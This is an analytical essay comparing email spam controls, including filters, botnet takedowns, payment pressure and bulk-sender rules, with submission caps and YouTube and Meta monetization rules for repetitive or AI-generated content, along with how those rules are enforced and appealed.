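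Counting messages also overstated spam's load on the network. In the third quarter of 2004, spam made up 80 percent of messages but only 21 percent of email bandwidth, because the average spam message was less than a tenth the size of a legitimate one.

Filters made mistakes and cost money. Lyris, a marketing-software company, estimated that American providers wrongly filtered 3.3 percent of legitimate marketing email in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 percent in the second. Providers limited the harm from these errors by moving doubtful messages to a junk folder, where recipients could still find them. Businesses reportedly spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004.

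Providers did use one kind of volume rule successfully. Spammers were sending much of their spam through large numbers of home computers they had taken over, known as zombies. Many zombies bypassed the provider's mail server by connecting directly to the recipient's. Providers closed that route for most customers and capped how many messages each could send. One provider that did both told the FTC that the share of spam leaving its network through zombies had fallen almost to zero. Few home users need to send thousands of emails, so the cap affected few of them, and providers could make exceptions for those who ran their own servers. But the world had thousands of providers, and spammers could move to networks without a cap.

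Spammers also changed what they sent. An industry group counted 176 different phishing attacks (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or account details) in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005, though better reporting may explain part of the increase. The CAN-SPAM Act did not cover phishing, because a phishing message is not an advertisement. The FTC saw no need to extend the act, since fraud laws already applied. The agency most wanted authentication, which lets a receiving server check that a message really comes from the domain it names. Gmail now requires bulk senders to use it.

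### Shutting down the senders

A botnet is a network of zombies that takes orders from one operator, who sends them through computers called control servers. In November 2008, two internet companies cut off McColo, a hosting firm in California that housed the control servers of several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, but returned to near its earlier level within about five months as the operators found other hosts.

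In March 2011, Microsoft went to court to take over the control servers of another botnet, Rustock, and spam fell by about a third. These takedowns had much larger and faster effects than any the evidence shows for CAN-SPAM. Spam's recovery after McColo shows that takedowns are limited because they remove equipment but leave the business profitable.

### The price of a sale

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how profitable that business was. They infiltrated the Storm botnet and altered some of the messages it was already sending so that the links led to websites they had built. One site imitated an online pharmacy, recorded when a visitor tried to pay, and then returned an error so that nobody lost money.

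Over 26 days, the botnet sent about 350 million of these pharmacy messages. They led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase per 12.5 million messages. The purchases would have totaled $2,731.88. With only 28 attempts, the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower, and the study covered only one botnet selling one kind of product. The researchers controlled a small part of Storm, and they extrapolated that all of its pharmacy spam might bring in around $3.5 million a year.

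At that rate, a million messages earn about $8. Hiring somebody to send them cost a little under $80, so a pharmacy that paid the market price would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the botnet's operators were probably also closely involved in the pharmacy. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have wiped out the revenue. Metchis and Singleton had considered charging senders this way, but saw that a provider able to identify a spammer well enough to bill him could also block him.

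The thresholds in American law are very small compared with these numbers. At the campaign's average rate, the sender would have passed the 100-message threshold in under a second.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) then looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and traced the domain registrars and web hosts behind the sites. They placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software in the study.

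A spammer can replace a blocked domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but a new account for taking card payments needs a bank willing to accept a risky customer and may take days or weeks to set up. The bank may also hold back some of the money. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied brand owners who targeted these accounts. They bought counterfeit goods, identified the bank from the payment and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which pressed the bank to close the account. Sellers who faced persistent complaints lost sales, and some gave up.

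Payment pressure requires somebody willing to keep making test purchases, and it works only on spammers who sell things by card, so it would not have stopped a phishing gang. Where it applied, it dealt with the weakness of the takedowns, because a seller who cannot collect the money gains nothing by sending more messages.

### Email and ranked feeds

The economics of spam apply fairly well to AI-generated content. If making another video costs almost nothing, a producer can keep going even when very few videos succeed, and removing individual videos will not discourage him much. YouTube is in a stronger position than any mail provider was because it stores the videos, decides whom to recommend them to and pays the producers. For channels that depend on advertising, it can therefore both filter videos and withhold payment.

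The comparison between email and video starts to fail at delivery. An email reaches an inbox unless somebody stops it, but a video reaches a viewer only if a ranking system selects it or the viewer looks for it. Even a million videos that the system never recommends take up storage but little of anyone's time, so the number of uploads is a worse measure of the burden on a platform's users than the number of emails was for a mail provider's users.

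Consent is harder to carry over from email to video platforms. Following a channel is much like subscribing to a newsletter, but viewers don't give permission for each recommended video, and a rule that required it would abolish recommendations. The nearest equivalent is a setting that lets viewers decline AI-generated content. The platform would need to test whether content is AI-generated to honour that choice. A spam filter doesn't need such a test, because it does not matter to the recipient whether a person or a program wrote the advertisement.

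Mail providers also had a clear signal of what people disliked. Many large providers treat spam as mail that their users complain about, according to CircleID. One in 12.5 million recipients of the pharmacy messages bought something, whereas Bandar Apna Dost, the AI monkey channel, has had more than two billion views. A ranking system that learns from viewing time will count those views as approval. Some viewers may regret the time they spent, but they are unlikely to report the channel.

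Some AI-generated material arrives the way email does, with nobody ranking it before a person has to deal with it. This is true of stories submitted to Clarkesworld and security reports sent to curl, so the experience with spam is a better guide in those cases. Clarkesworld's separate queue for suspicious stories works much like a junk folder.

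## Numerical limits on sending and uploading

A numerical limit can be a hard cap or a threshold. A hard cap stops the producer at a set number, so under a cap of three books a day, a fourth is rejected. A threshold lets the producer continue but adds duties. A cap can ruin an honest producer who works in bulk, while a threshold usually means some extra administration.

### The threshold for bulk email

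Gmail and Yahoo introduced new requirements for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. This threshold affects senders who have done nothing wrong, unlike those in the CAN-SPAM Act.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender, at any volume, to keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent of messages, or 15 per 5,000. Bulk senders must also authenticate their messages with SPF, which lists the servers that may send for a domain, and DKIM, which adds a cryptographic signature. The domain in the visible "From" line must match one that passed the check. Bulk senders must also publish a DMARC record, which specifies how receiving servers should handle messages that fail. Marketing emails need a one-click unsubscribe, but password resets and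 booking confirmations do not.

Gmail's penalties depend on which rule a bulk sender breaks. If messages fail authentication, Gmail may reject them or put them in the spam folder, and it has enforced this more strictly since November 2025. A sender who leaves out the unsubscribe button or exceeds the complaint ceiling loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. After exceeding the ceiling, the sender regains access by keeping its complaint rate under 0.3 percent for seven days in a row. Complaints also hurt delivery directly, starting at a rate of about 0.1 percent.

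Google's threshold is fairly hard to avoid by splitting mail across addresses, because Google adds together all messages from the same primary domain. A shop that sends 2,500 messages from its main address and 2,500 from its promotions subdomain is therefore a bulk sender. Anyone who reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, and Google enforces its rules faster against new domains. A sender could still use several unrelated domains but would gain little, because the complaint ceiling applies to all of them anyway.

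Yahoo imposes similar duties, but its *FAQs* state, "We will not specify a volume threshold." This makes it harder for spammers to stay just below the threshold, but honest senders don't know where it is either. Yahoo also counts forged messages towards the total of the domain they imitate, so a bakery that emails 200 customers could become a bulk sender because a spammer forges its domain. Yahoo recommends that the bakery publish a DMARC policy telling receivers to quarantine or reject forgeries. Small senders may find it simplest to comply anyway, as City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* recommends to everyone regardless of volume.

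### What the threshold changed

According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google later reported a 65 percent reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. This is good evidence that senders complied with the rule, but weaker evidence that spam fell, because spammers can authenticate their own domains and harmless newsletters may fail the check.

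In 2022, Gmail began to require some form of authentication from every sender, regardless of volume, and unauthenticated messages fell by 75 percent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. If the reduction from the 2024 rules came on top of this one, then of every 100 unauthenticated messages before 2022, the 2022 rule removed 75 and the 2024 rules removed about 16.

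Gmail users also reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) attributes the drop to new security features, including a language model that Google trained on spam and phishing. The drop is therefore weak evidence of the bulk-sender rules' effect.

Many senders did only what the rules required. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the email settings of the million most popular domains in July 2026. He found DMARC records on 458,467 of them and a clear jump in adoption after the 2024 rules. The owners of only 46.9 percent of these domains asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing messages, and the trend was slightly downwards. Most of the others asked receivers to do nothing, which is all that Gmail requires, and 58,064 domains had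 the same one-line record. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* describes the same pattern among domains that adopted DMARC in response to the rules, although dmarcian sells DMARC services and has an interest in stricter requirements.

A threshold can also determine who faces a cap. *Zoho Caps Unauthenticated Sender Domains at 5,000 Emails a Day* (Touil, 2026) reports that the marketing service Zoho will limit unauthenticated domains to 5,000 emails a day from 14 December 2026. A legitimate company can escape this cap by proving that it controls its domain, which is a much smaller burden than giving up most of its mailing list.

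### Amazon's limit on new books

In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, lowered its limit on new titles to three a day per user, according to Publishers Weekly. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, presented the step as a safeguard against a flood of AI-generated books. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing and expected the limit to affect very few publishers.

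A limit of three books a day allows 1,095 a year, which is more than any novelist needs, so it should wrongly block almost no individual authors. It also does little to hinder somebody who uses a language model to publish two bad books every day. If the limit affects very few publishers, it can't be preventing much abuse unless a handful of accounts were responsible for most of it. Because there was no spike in new titles for the limit to reverse, a fall in their number would not show whether it was working.

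A lower limit would catch more bulk producers, but it would start to inconvenience ordinary publishers too. Amazon now mentions a limit on its help page without giving the number, so it can change the limit without announcing it.

### Why a cap per person does not cap the total

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets each person be an author on at most five submissions for its 2027 meeting. The organisers feared that AI tools would bring in more papers than their committee could discuss properly. The two previous editions had each received about 800 submissions, and STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without measures to limit growth.

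The public list on STOC's website showed 1,665 papers on 3 November 2026, the day after the deadline. Some may have dropped out since, because authors had another two weeks to submit a required video.

There is no good reason to think that the cap caused this increase. Submissions also rose by 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which covers machine learning. STOC might have received more papers without its cap, but nobody knows how many because there is no uncapped STOC to compare it with.

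The total could still double under a per-person limit if most people are well below it. Suppose 1,600 people write 800 papers, with three authors on each. That makes 2,400 author places, or 1.5 per person. If everyone went up to the limit of five, they would fill 8,000 places and submit about 2,667 papers. Each newcomer raises the maximum. A conference can cap the total directly by closing submissions when it is full, as Clarkesworld did for a few weeks, but then it turns away good work that arrives late.

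A cap on individuals can reduce the total only if a few people produce much of it. ICLR set its 2027 limit at 20 papers per author, even though fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded 20 the year before. The organisers thought they could defend a much lower limit, but worried about junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisors sign.

ICLR added a stricter limit for people without a record in the field. They may submit only one paper on which no author is experienced enough to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no author with that experience, and about 40 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all submissions, came from people who had submitted several. The organisers expected this share to be much higher in 2027, but rejecting all of these papers in 2026 would have made little difference to a total that tripled.

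If an author exceeds a quota, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone is within the limits. This spares the organisers from judging the excess papers, but the best paper is as likely to be rejected as the worst.

### When account splitting pays

Researchers have little reason to submit to a conference under a second identity, because they want credit under their own names. Producers on most platforms mainly want money, which an extra account can earn just as well.

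Suppose a platform allows each account *k* items a day. Each item earns *r* after production costs, the account lasts *d* days before the platform closes it, and opening another one costs *c*. Splitting pays when

*k* × *r* × *d* > *c*.

If an account is capped at three items a day, lasts 30 days, costs $5 and earns $0.50 an item, it publishes 90 items and earns $45, or $40 after the cost of the account. The cap adds less than six cents to the cost of each item. A producer publishing 300 items a day needs 100 accounts, which cost $500 and bring in $4,500 over the month.

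Lowering the cap is a poor way to make this unprofitable because, with the other figures unchanged, *k* would have to fall below one item every three days, a limit that would also restrict many ordinary users. The platform could instead close accounts within about three days or raise the cost of an account above $45.

These figures are illustrative, and earnings per item vary the most. A fraudster may need just one success, since the money the man in Kozhikode lost would buy tens of thousands of $5 accounts.

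### Identity checks, deposits and delayed payment

Delayed payment shortens the part of an account's life that earns money. If the platform pays for each item 27 days after publication and keeps whatever it still owes when it closes an account, an account that lasts 30 days is paid only for items from its first three days. It earns $4.50, for a net loss of 50 cents. An honest producer is eventually paid in full but waits almost a month for the first payment. Delay has no effect on propagandists or fraudsters, who do not rely on the platform for income.

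A deposit raises the cost of an account directly. If the platform took a $50 deposit and kept it when it closed an account for abuse, each account in the example would cost $55 and earn $45. A user with savings who follows the rules loses almost nothing, because the platform returns the deposit. For someone living on $3 a day, the deposit is more than two weeks' income, and they would lose all of it if the platform wrongly closed their account.

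Another approach is to charge only for bad behaviour. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* (Greenberg and Cheriton, 2018) proposes that bulk senders label each advertisement by subject, so that recipients can filter out what doesn't interest them. Senders would pay a small charge for each message they label wrongly. Everyone else would pay nothing, which matters because, as Greenberg and Cheriton note, people have refused to pay to email their friends and family. Opening extra accounts does not reduce the charge, since it applies per message. However, somebody has to decide which labels are wrong.

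Identity checks make accounts more expensive, because the producer needs another person's documents or cooperation for each one. They can also help the platform close accounts sooner. Suppose the platform discovers abusive accounts at random, after 30 days on average. If verified names let it link ten accounts and close them all when it discovers any one, the group lasts about three days on average. Each account then earns about $4.50, which is less than the $5 it cost before adding the expense of the extra identities.

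A producer may get around a limit by paying other people to lend their names. ICLR expects something similar, with experienced researchers accepting "gift authorships" on papers they did not work on so that newcomers can avoid the one-paper limit. The organisers have asked people to report such offers.

Identity checks also exclude users who lack the right documents and endanger those with good reasons to hide their identity. A platform can let a dissident publish under a pen name after checking her passport, but someone could steal the record or a court could demand it. Email authentication is less intrusive because it only establishes who controls a domain. It is also less effective at supporting a cap, because a sender who reaches the limit can register a new domain for a few dollars.

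STOC combined its cap with named authors and a required video for every paper. Its *Author Video Instructions* require the video to run 20 to 30 minutes and show a listed author explaining the work on camera. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Five papers therefore require roughly two hours of finished video, however the authors divide the papers among themselves. In the calculation, the video lowers *r* for every item, so a producer can't spread the work over more output as he can the price of an account.

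The requirement can also screen out good papers. Reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, which puts good mathematicians who speak badly at a disadvantage. Naming authors also removes the protection that anonymous review gives people without a reputation. ICLR compromised by hiding names during review and publishing them afterwards, even for rejected papers.

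### Legitimate producers who work in bulk

A publisher with 1,000 out-of-copyright books ready to reissue would need 334 days to put them on Amazon at three a day. A translation house issuing one novel in 12 languages would need four days if each translation counted as a title. An automated local news service might turn one release of government data into 300 reports, one for each town, and would need 100 days to upload them to a platform with the same limit. The cap would harm the news service most, because its reports, unlike old books, would lose value during the delay.

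ICLR's organisers acknowledge that their limits will constrain established researchers from other disciplines, who may count as newcomers because they have published in venues that aren't on the conference's list. They also mention junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier conferences rejected after careless reviews. Organisers can't use the number of submissions to distinguish these researchers from people who generated as many papers in a weekend.

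The usual remedy is to allow exceptions. STOC lets authors write to the chair with a justification, and Amazon invites anyone who expects to create many titles regularly to contact it. For a publisher that gets an exception, Amazon's cap works much like a threshold, with the extra duty of explaining what the books are. The exception is less useful to a small publisher that needs an answer today, or to one that can't explain its business without revealing who is behind it.

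## Repetition and originality tests in platform payment rules

YouTube's payment rules set no limit on how much a channel may publish. Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety at the company, said in July 2026 that AI can help people make "a higher volume of high-quality content that we want to encourage" (TechRepublic, *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, 2026). But a channel can lose its income if its videos are too similar to one another or to somebody else's. Such rules pose little risk to a producer of 300 different videos, but they might pose more to the automated news service, whose 300 town reports all come from one template.

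The rules govern the YouTube Partner Program, through which YouTube shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators. The program had about 3 million channels in 2025, according to PPC Land.

### Two new names in two years

On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and explained that this meant repetitive or mass-produced videos. A community manager quoted by PPC Land called the change minor. The announcement gave two examples of mass production: channels with many narrated stories that differ only superficially, and channels whose slideshows all have the same narration.

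Halprin later acknowledged that creators did not find the new name very helpful. In July 2026 YouTube changed the name again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content", and listed two more categories beside it. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that "our rules around content monetization have not changed".

YouTube changed its published test between June and August 2026. In June, it told creators that a channel was fine if the average viewer could clearly tell that its content differed from video to video. The new text omits that sentence and covers videos that look as if they came from a template, or that may feel repetitive to someone who watches several in a row. The substance of each video must still be "materially varied", and must now also offer creative, educational or other value.

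Suppose a channel has 200 videos about 200 castles, each giving a few dull facts about the building. Viewers can easily tell the videos apart, so the June wording protected the channel fairly well. Under the August wording, a reviewer could reject the channel because its videos add too little. YouTube's reviewers may have applied the stricter standard all along, in which case the company's statement is accurate and only the explanation is new. Creators who relied on the old explanation would still have been misled.

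### How reviewers judge a channel

YouTube applies the test to the channel as a whole. In an interview summarised in Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*, Halprin said that it makes no difference how many people have flagged a video, or whether the creator used AI, other computer graphics or no special tools. The repetition rule therefore needs no origin test, although one of YouTube's examples of a violation is AI content made from generic templates. (For music, YouTube adopted a rule in December 2026 that does depend on origin, as Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reports.)

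YouTube tells creators that its reviewers, who can't watch every video, may focus on a channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and the videos that account for most of its watch time. Reviewers may also read titles, descriptions and the "About" section. This is a sensible sample for a payment rule, because the most watched videos generally earn the most money. However, producers can manipulate it somewhat. A producer with 1,000 careless videos could make the next ten carefully so that the newest ones look better to a reviewer, but has much less control over which of the old ones are most popular.

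YouTube does not publish what share of a channel's videos must be repetitive before the channel loses its income. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* refers to "excessive amounts". This vagueness has the same advantage and drawback as Yahoo's unpublished threshold for bulk email.

Bandar Apna Dost, the AI monkey channel, shows how much YouTube's payment decisions depend on the reviewer. YouTube permits a series about the same characters if each video has a distinct storyline, focus or concept, but it refuses to pay for videos that repeatedly put characters in the same situation with the same outcome. Many of the monkey's adventures are variations on one set-up. A reviewer might accept them because the details of each plot differ or reject them because the overall pattern is the same.

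### Deception and harm on the same page

The categories that YouTube listed beside repetition in 2026 mostly deal with other problems. "Unsatisfying or off-putting content" includes series about animals in exaggerated distress, unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock people, and realistic images that trick viewers into believing in a fake celebrity death or natural disaster. It also covers videos that copy existing formats so closely that they feel interchangeable, which is still a concern about sameness. But the part about fake deaths and disasters is an accuracy rule, because those images deceive people even if the channel has never published anything like them.

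Halprin argued for the category on commercial grounds. Viewers had told YouTube that they disliked emotionally manipulative videos and did not want to return to the channels that posted them, or perhaps to the platform.

The other category, "AI personas related to sensitive topics", covers AI-generated characters who pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. YouTube's examples include an AI "doctor" who offers diagnoses and AI podcast hosts who give investment tips. The rule applies even if the advice is correct and nobody follows it. It is closer to a harm rule because it addresses the risk that viewers will trust an expert who does not exist. It also needs an origin test, since a human actor who reads the same advice from a script is not an AI persona. The men at their kitchen tables in the Virelox videos would fall outside this category, but the channels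 could still lose their income under the repetition rule because the scripts are nearly identical.

### Losing the money and losing the channel

A video that breaks these payment rules can stay on YouTube if it follows the site's separate hosting rules, as Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* points out. The creator keeps the audience and can still seek sponsors or ask viewers for donations.

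YouTube's *Spam Policy* is one of those hosting rules, and a producer who breaks it can lose the channel. It prohibits producers from using AI or other automation to publish large numbers of videos that hardly differ. YouTube's example is a channel that uses the same background music and repetitive AI imagery in many videos, with AI-generated scripts read aloud. Posting a few variations of a video, or trying out a new tool, is acceptable. The policy also covers coordinated networks of channels, so splitting the videos among 29 accounts is not a defence.

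This part of the spam policy tests for volume, repetition and method of production together, while the payment rule tests only for repetition. Somebody who edits 500 near-identical videos by hand can therefore lose payment without breaking the ban on automated mass production. For some spam violations, YouTube removes the content and issues a warning or a strike, and it may terminate a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days. It can also suspend payment or terminate the channel without waiting for three strikes.

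YouTube has some protection against producers who start again after losing the right to payment. They may not use new or existing channels to get around the decision, and YouTube can terminate all their channels if they try. It can also delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates a violation, and recover the associated earnings from money it has not yet paid out. This control over payments gives YouTube the same kind of power over advertising-funded channels that the card companies' banks had over spammers who sold pills.

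### Copying from other people

YouTube has a separate rule on "reused content", under which reviewers compare a channel's videos with material already online. A film critic may use clips, and a fan may comment on somebody else's video, but a compilation with little or no narration earns nothing. This holds even if the original creator gave permission, so the rule goes further than copyright. If reviewers can't clearly tell that the channel's creator made the content, YouTube may stop paying the whole channel.

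Meta's rules for Facebook are mainly of this type. Its *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) classes a video as original if the owner of the page filmed or produced it. Someone who uses other people's material must appear on screen and present something new, such as fresh information or analysis. It is not enough to watch along, pull faces or describe what the viewer can already see, or to add a border or captions or change the speed.

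Facebook shows unoriginal videos to fewer people. It may also stop recommending and paying accounts that keep posting mainly such videos. In July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, Meta was also testing links from duplicate videos to the original creator. These links could return some viewers to the creator, which fines and lost payments would not do.

Instagram, which Meta also owns, similarly defines content as unoriginal in its *Original Content Guidelines* if a user copied it from another account, either exactly or with only minor edits. The sanction affects whether Instagram recommends the content, so it can apply to users who were never paid. X has a payment rule that instead targets deception. Hutchinson notes that it limits what creators can earn from AI-generated deepfakes.

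Facebook's definition leaves a large gap for synthetic content. An account owner who generates 500 videos from one template has arguably produced them all himself, and none is a copy of someone else's. The monkey channel could therefore pass Facebook's test more easily than YouTube's. But a teacher who uses archive footage and prefers not to show her face would find it harder to qualify on Facebook than on YouTube, where explaining what she added can be enough.

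Meta reports that views of original Reels, Facebook's short videos, and time spent watching them both approximately doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because it does not show what happened to unoriginal Reels. If views of those also doubled, original creators' share of views would have stayed the same.

### How similar is too similar?

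A computer can compare two scripts by listing the short phrases in each, such as every run of five consecutive words. It counts the distinct phrases that appear in both scripts and divides by the number that appear in at least one. The result, known as the Jaccard index, ranges from 0 for scripts with no phrases in common to 1 for scripts with exactly the same phrases.

Suppose two scripts have 200 phrases each and share 150 of them. Each script has 50 phrases of its own, so there are 250 distinct phrases and the overlap is 150/250 = 0.6. A producer then asks a language model to reword one script until the two share only 60 phrases. Each now has 140 of its own, so the total rises to 340 and the overlap falls to 60/340 ≈ 0.18. The story, claims and pictures may be unchanged.

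If the platform acted on any overlap of 0.5 or more, the producer would have to change far less. Changing 17 of the 150 shared phrases would leave 133 shared out of 267, just under the limit. Changing one word can alter five of these five-word phrases, so four well-placed word changes could be enough.

The platform could lower its limit to 0.15 and catch the reworded pair. But two original episodes of a cooking series could also share 60 of 200 phrases, because they have the same greeting, safety advice and sign-off. Their overlap would also be 0.18, so the measure could not distinguish them from the reworded pair.

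Rewording a text by hand took hours and copying it took seconds, but a language model makes rewording quick too. Riddance could match the Virelox transcripts because the network had left hundreds of passages unchanged, and a more careful operator would have reworded them. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem from inside a large video platform, which it does not name. Coordinated spammers there use generative AI to make unique, localised variations of the same material, and checks on individual items fail to stop them.

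Their system, in use on that platform, looks for groups of related accounts and patterns in what they publish. It compares meaning as well as wording, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Rewording a script therefore does little to avoid detection. The producer has to change the plot, which takes a bit more work, but language models can do that too.

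A repetition rule that relies on automated comparison will therefore probably become much less effective against determined producers. It will still catch people who copy carelessly and some who repeat themselves for good reasons. Evidence linking accounts to each other should stay useful longer, because a spammer has to pay for separate accounts and equipment, while new wording costs almost nothing.

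### What a human reviewer adds

YouTube's written rule does not depend on phrase counts. Reviewers are supposed to judge the substance of a video, which rewording does not change. If every video on a channel showed a monkey stealing fruit and being forgiven, for example, a person who watched ten in a row would notice the repetition even if the narration were worded differently each time.

YouTube could also afford human review here, because it only has to review the channels it pays, not every upload. Spending half an hour a year on each of 3 million channels would take about 750 reviewers working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. However, half an hour is not long for a channel with 500 videos.

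A producer might respond by making each video different in substance as well. Viewers would then get the variety the rule was meant to protect, and it is unclear what complaint about repetition would remain. Someone could still object that the videos are dull or that a machine made them, but a repetition rule is a poor way to address quality or origin.

The harder problem is that reviewers can disagree about whether a video "may feel repetitive". Two billion views suggest that many people don't mind the monkey videos. YouTube has been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale, according to Constantin. The answers could show whether people resent videos they still watch. But they could also penalise an unpopular style, and viewers who assume that every faceless video is AI-generated would mark down human work.

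### Series, lessons and nursery rhymes

Most television series repeat a situation, such as a detective solving a new murder each week. YouTube's allowance for distinct storylines should protect such series, and YouTube also lets creators use the same intro and outro throughout. The storyline allowance works less well for formats where little is meant to happen, such as rain sounds or guided meditation, because a new storyline would spoil the video.

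YouTube compares tutorials with other people's videos as well as with the rest of their own channel. Halprin said that tutorials can fall under the rule if they repeat material already common on YouTube and add nothing original. This makes sense for a producer who rephrases the most popular guide to fixing a tap 50 times, but a good new tutorial will also repeat most of the steps in older ones, because there are only so many correct ways to fix a tap. A plumber who explains those steps more clearly has added something useful, though a comparison of transcripts would hardly show it. A maths teacher with 300 worked examples in the same layout has a similar problem. YouTube's exception for educational value should help her if the reviewer watches enough of the examples to see that the problems get harder.

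Repetition tests are awkward to apply to children's channels because small children like repetition. A counting song has to repeat itself, and a channel might reasonably publish the same song with ducks, then frogs, then buses. YouTube's additional quality principles for videos made for children count against those that promote products heavily, encourage bad behaviour, are falsely presented as educational, make no sense, sensationalise or put familiar characters in inappropriate situations. YouTube notes that incomprehensible videos often come from mass production, but it does not list repetition itself as a fault.

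A single children's video that breaks these principles may earn little or nothing, while a channel that focuses heavily on low-quality videos may lose payment altogether. This is gentler than judging only the channel, because a creator with one bad video can keep the income from the rest. The general rule on repetition still applies, so the channel with the ducks and the buses needs a reviewer who understands why its songs are so alike.

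Companies that run several channels face a different risk. They often use the same templates, upload schedules and equipment across channels, and Fstoppers reports that the media analyst Jim Louderback is concerned this makes an efficient publisher look like a spam network. A language school that publishes the same lesson in 12 languages on 12 channels would show many of the same signs.

### How often YouTube gets it wrong

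YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, mostly for spam, scams, impersonation and other deceptive or repetitive content, according to Creator Handbook. The company did not say how many terminations it later reversed. It also does not appear to have published how many channels lost only their payments for repetition, which would be more useful here.

IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* notes that YouTube removed or emptied only 16 AI channels in the January 2026 clean-up, but that they had about 35 million subscribers in total and many had appeared in Kapwing's earlier list of top AI channels. This shows that YouTube will act against popular channels that presumably earned it advertising money, but it is weak evidence of how YouTube treats the thousands of smaller ones.

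Liu and colleagues report that their system led to the termination of 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months. The platform seems likely to be YouTube, though Google has not confirmed this. If so, that would be about 2 percent of the channels YouTube terminates in six months at its 2025 rate.

Fstoppers gives the system's overturn rate as less than 1 percent, but an overturn rate counts only the mistakes that somebody reversed. If one in ten wrongly terminated clusters won an appeal, an overturn rate of 1 percent would mean that 10 percent of the terminations were wrong. The European Commission reports that platforms in general have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. The two figures don't conflict, because the Commission counted only decisions that users had challenged and included every kind of content and sanction.

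Andrew Perkins runs The Remembrancer, a YouTube channel about the fictional history of the game Warhammer 40,000, and says a long video takes him around 50 hours. On 18 December 2025, YouTube mistakenly stopped paying him, citing "inauthentic content". He appealed the same day and lost on 23 December. Wargamer's *YouTube reinstates popular Warhammer 40k loretuber after nuking his channel* reports that he showed the magazine handwritten notes, hundreds of script files and the project file for his latest video.

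YouTube told Perkins that a "significant portion" of his videos broke the rule but refused to say which ones. His next chance to appeal would have been 3 March. Wargamer sent the company questions on 8 January, and a day later YouTube restored his payments and said it had suspended him by mistake. It did not explain the mistake. The rule at the time covered channels that exclusively read out other people's work. Perkins's videos combine his own narration with quotations from novels, so a reviewer or a program may have mistaken them for such readings.

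We can't tell from one case how common such errors are, but this appeal failed on the same evidence that later persuaded YouTube, and a journalist's email may have achieved more than the formal procedure. Creators without press coverage don't have that option. According to Creator Handbook, YouTube said in November 2025 that it had reviewed hundreds of social media complaints about its enforcement and found most of the decisions correct. However, YouTube was reviewing its own decisions, and many could have been wrong even if most were correct.

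### Appeals and the duty to give reasons

A creator has 21 days after a suspension to appeal, and YouTube promises a decision within 14 days. If the creator wins, YouTube restores payments within another 30 days. A creator who appeals immediately and wins could go up to 44 days without advertising income. A creator who loses can apply to rejoin the programme 90 days after the suspension.

In some cases YouTube gives seven days' warning, and an appeal during that week pauses the suspension until YouTube decides. This protects honest creators, and the drawback is modest, since a channel that deserves to lose its income keeps it for up to three weeks longer. It would be a good default for repetition cases, where a few more weeks of similar videos will rarely hurt anyone. The argument is weaker for an AI "doctor", whose videos could harm viewers during those weeks.

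In some appeals, the creator submits a video of less than five minutes showing how he films or edits his work. He can use a voiceover instead of appearing on camera, so faceless creators can appeal this way too. This evidence is relevant to the rule on reused content, which depends on whether the creator made the videos. It is less relevant to the repetition rule, because a person can make 500 nearly identical videos by hand. This kind of appeal also favours people who keep records. Perkins had plenty of notes, but someone who records in a single take may have nothing to show except the finished video.

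The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires a hosting service to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it penalises a user over content that is illegal or breaks its terms. The text of Article 17 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* lists the "suspension, termination or other restriction of monetary payments" among these penalties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement must give the grounds for the decision and the facts and circumstances behind it.

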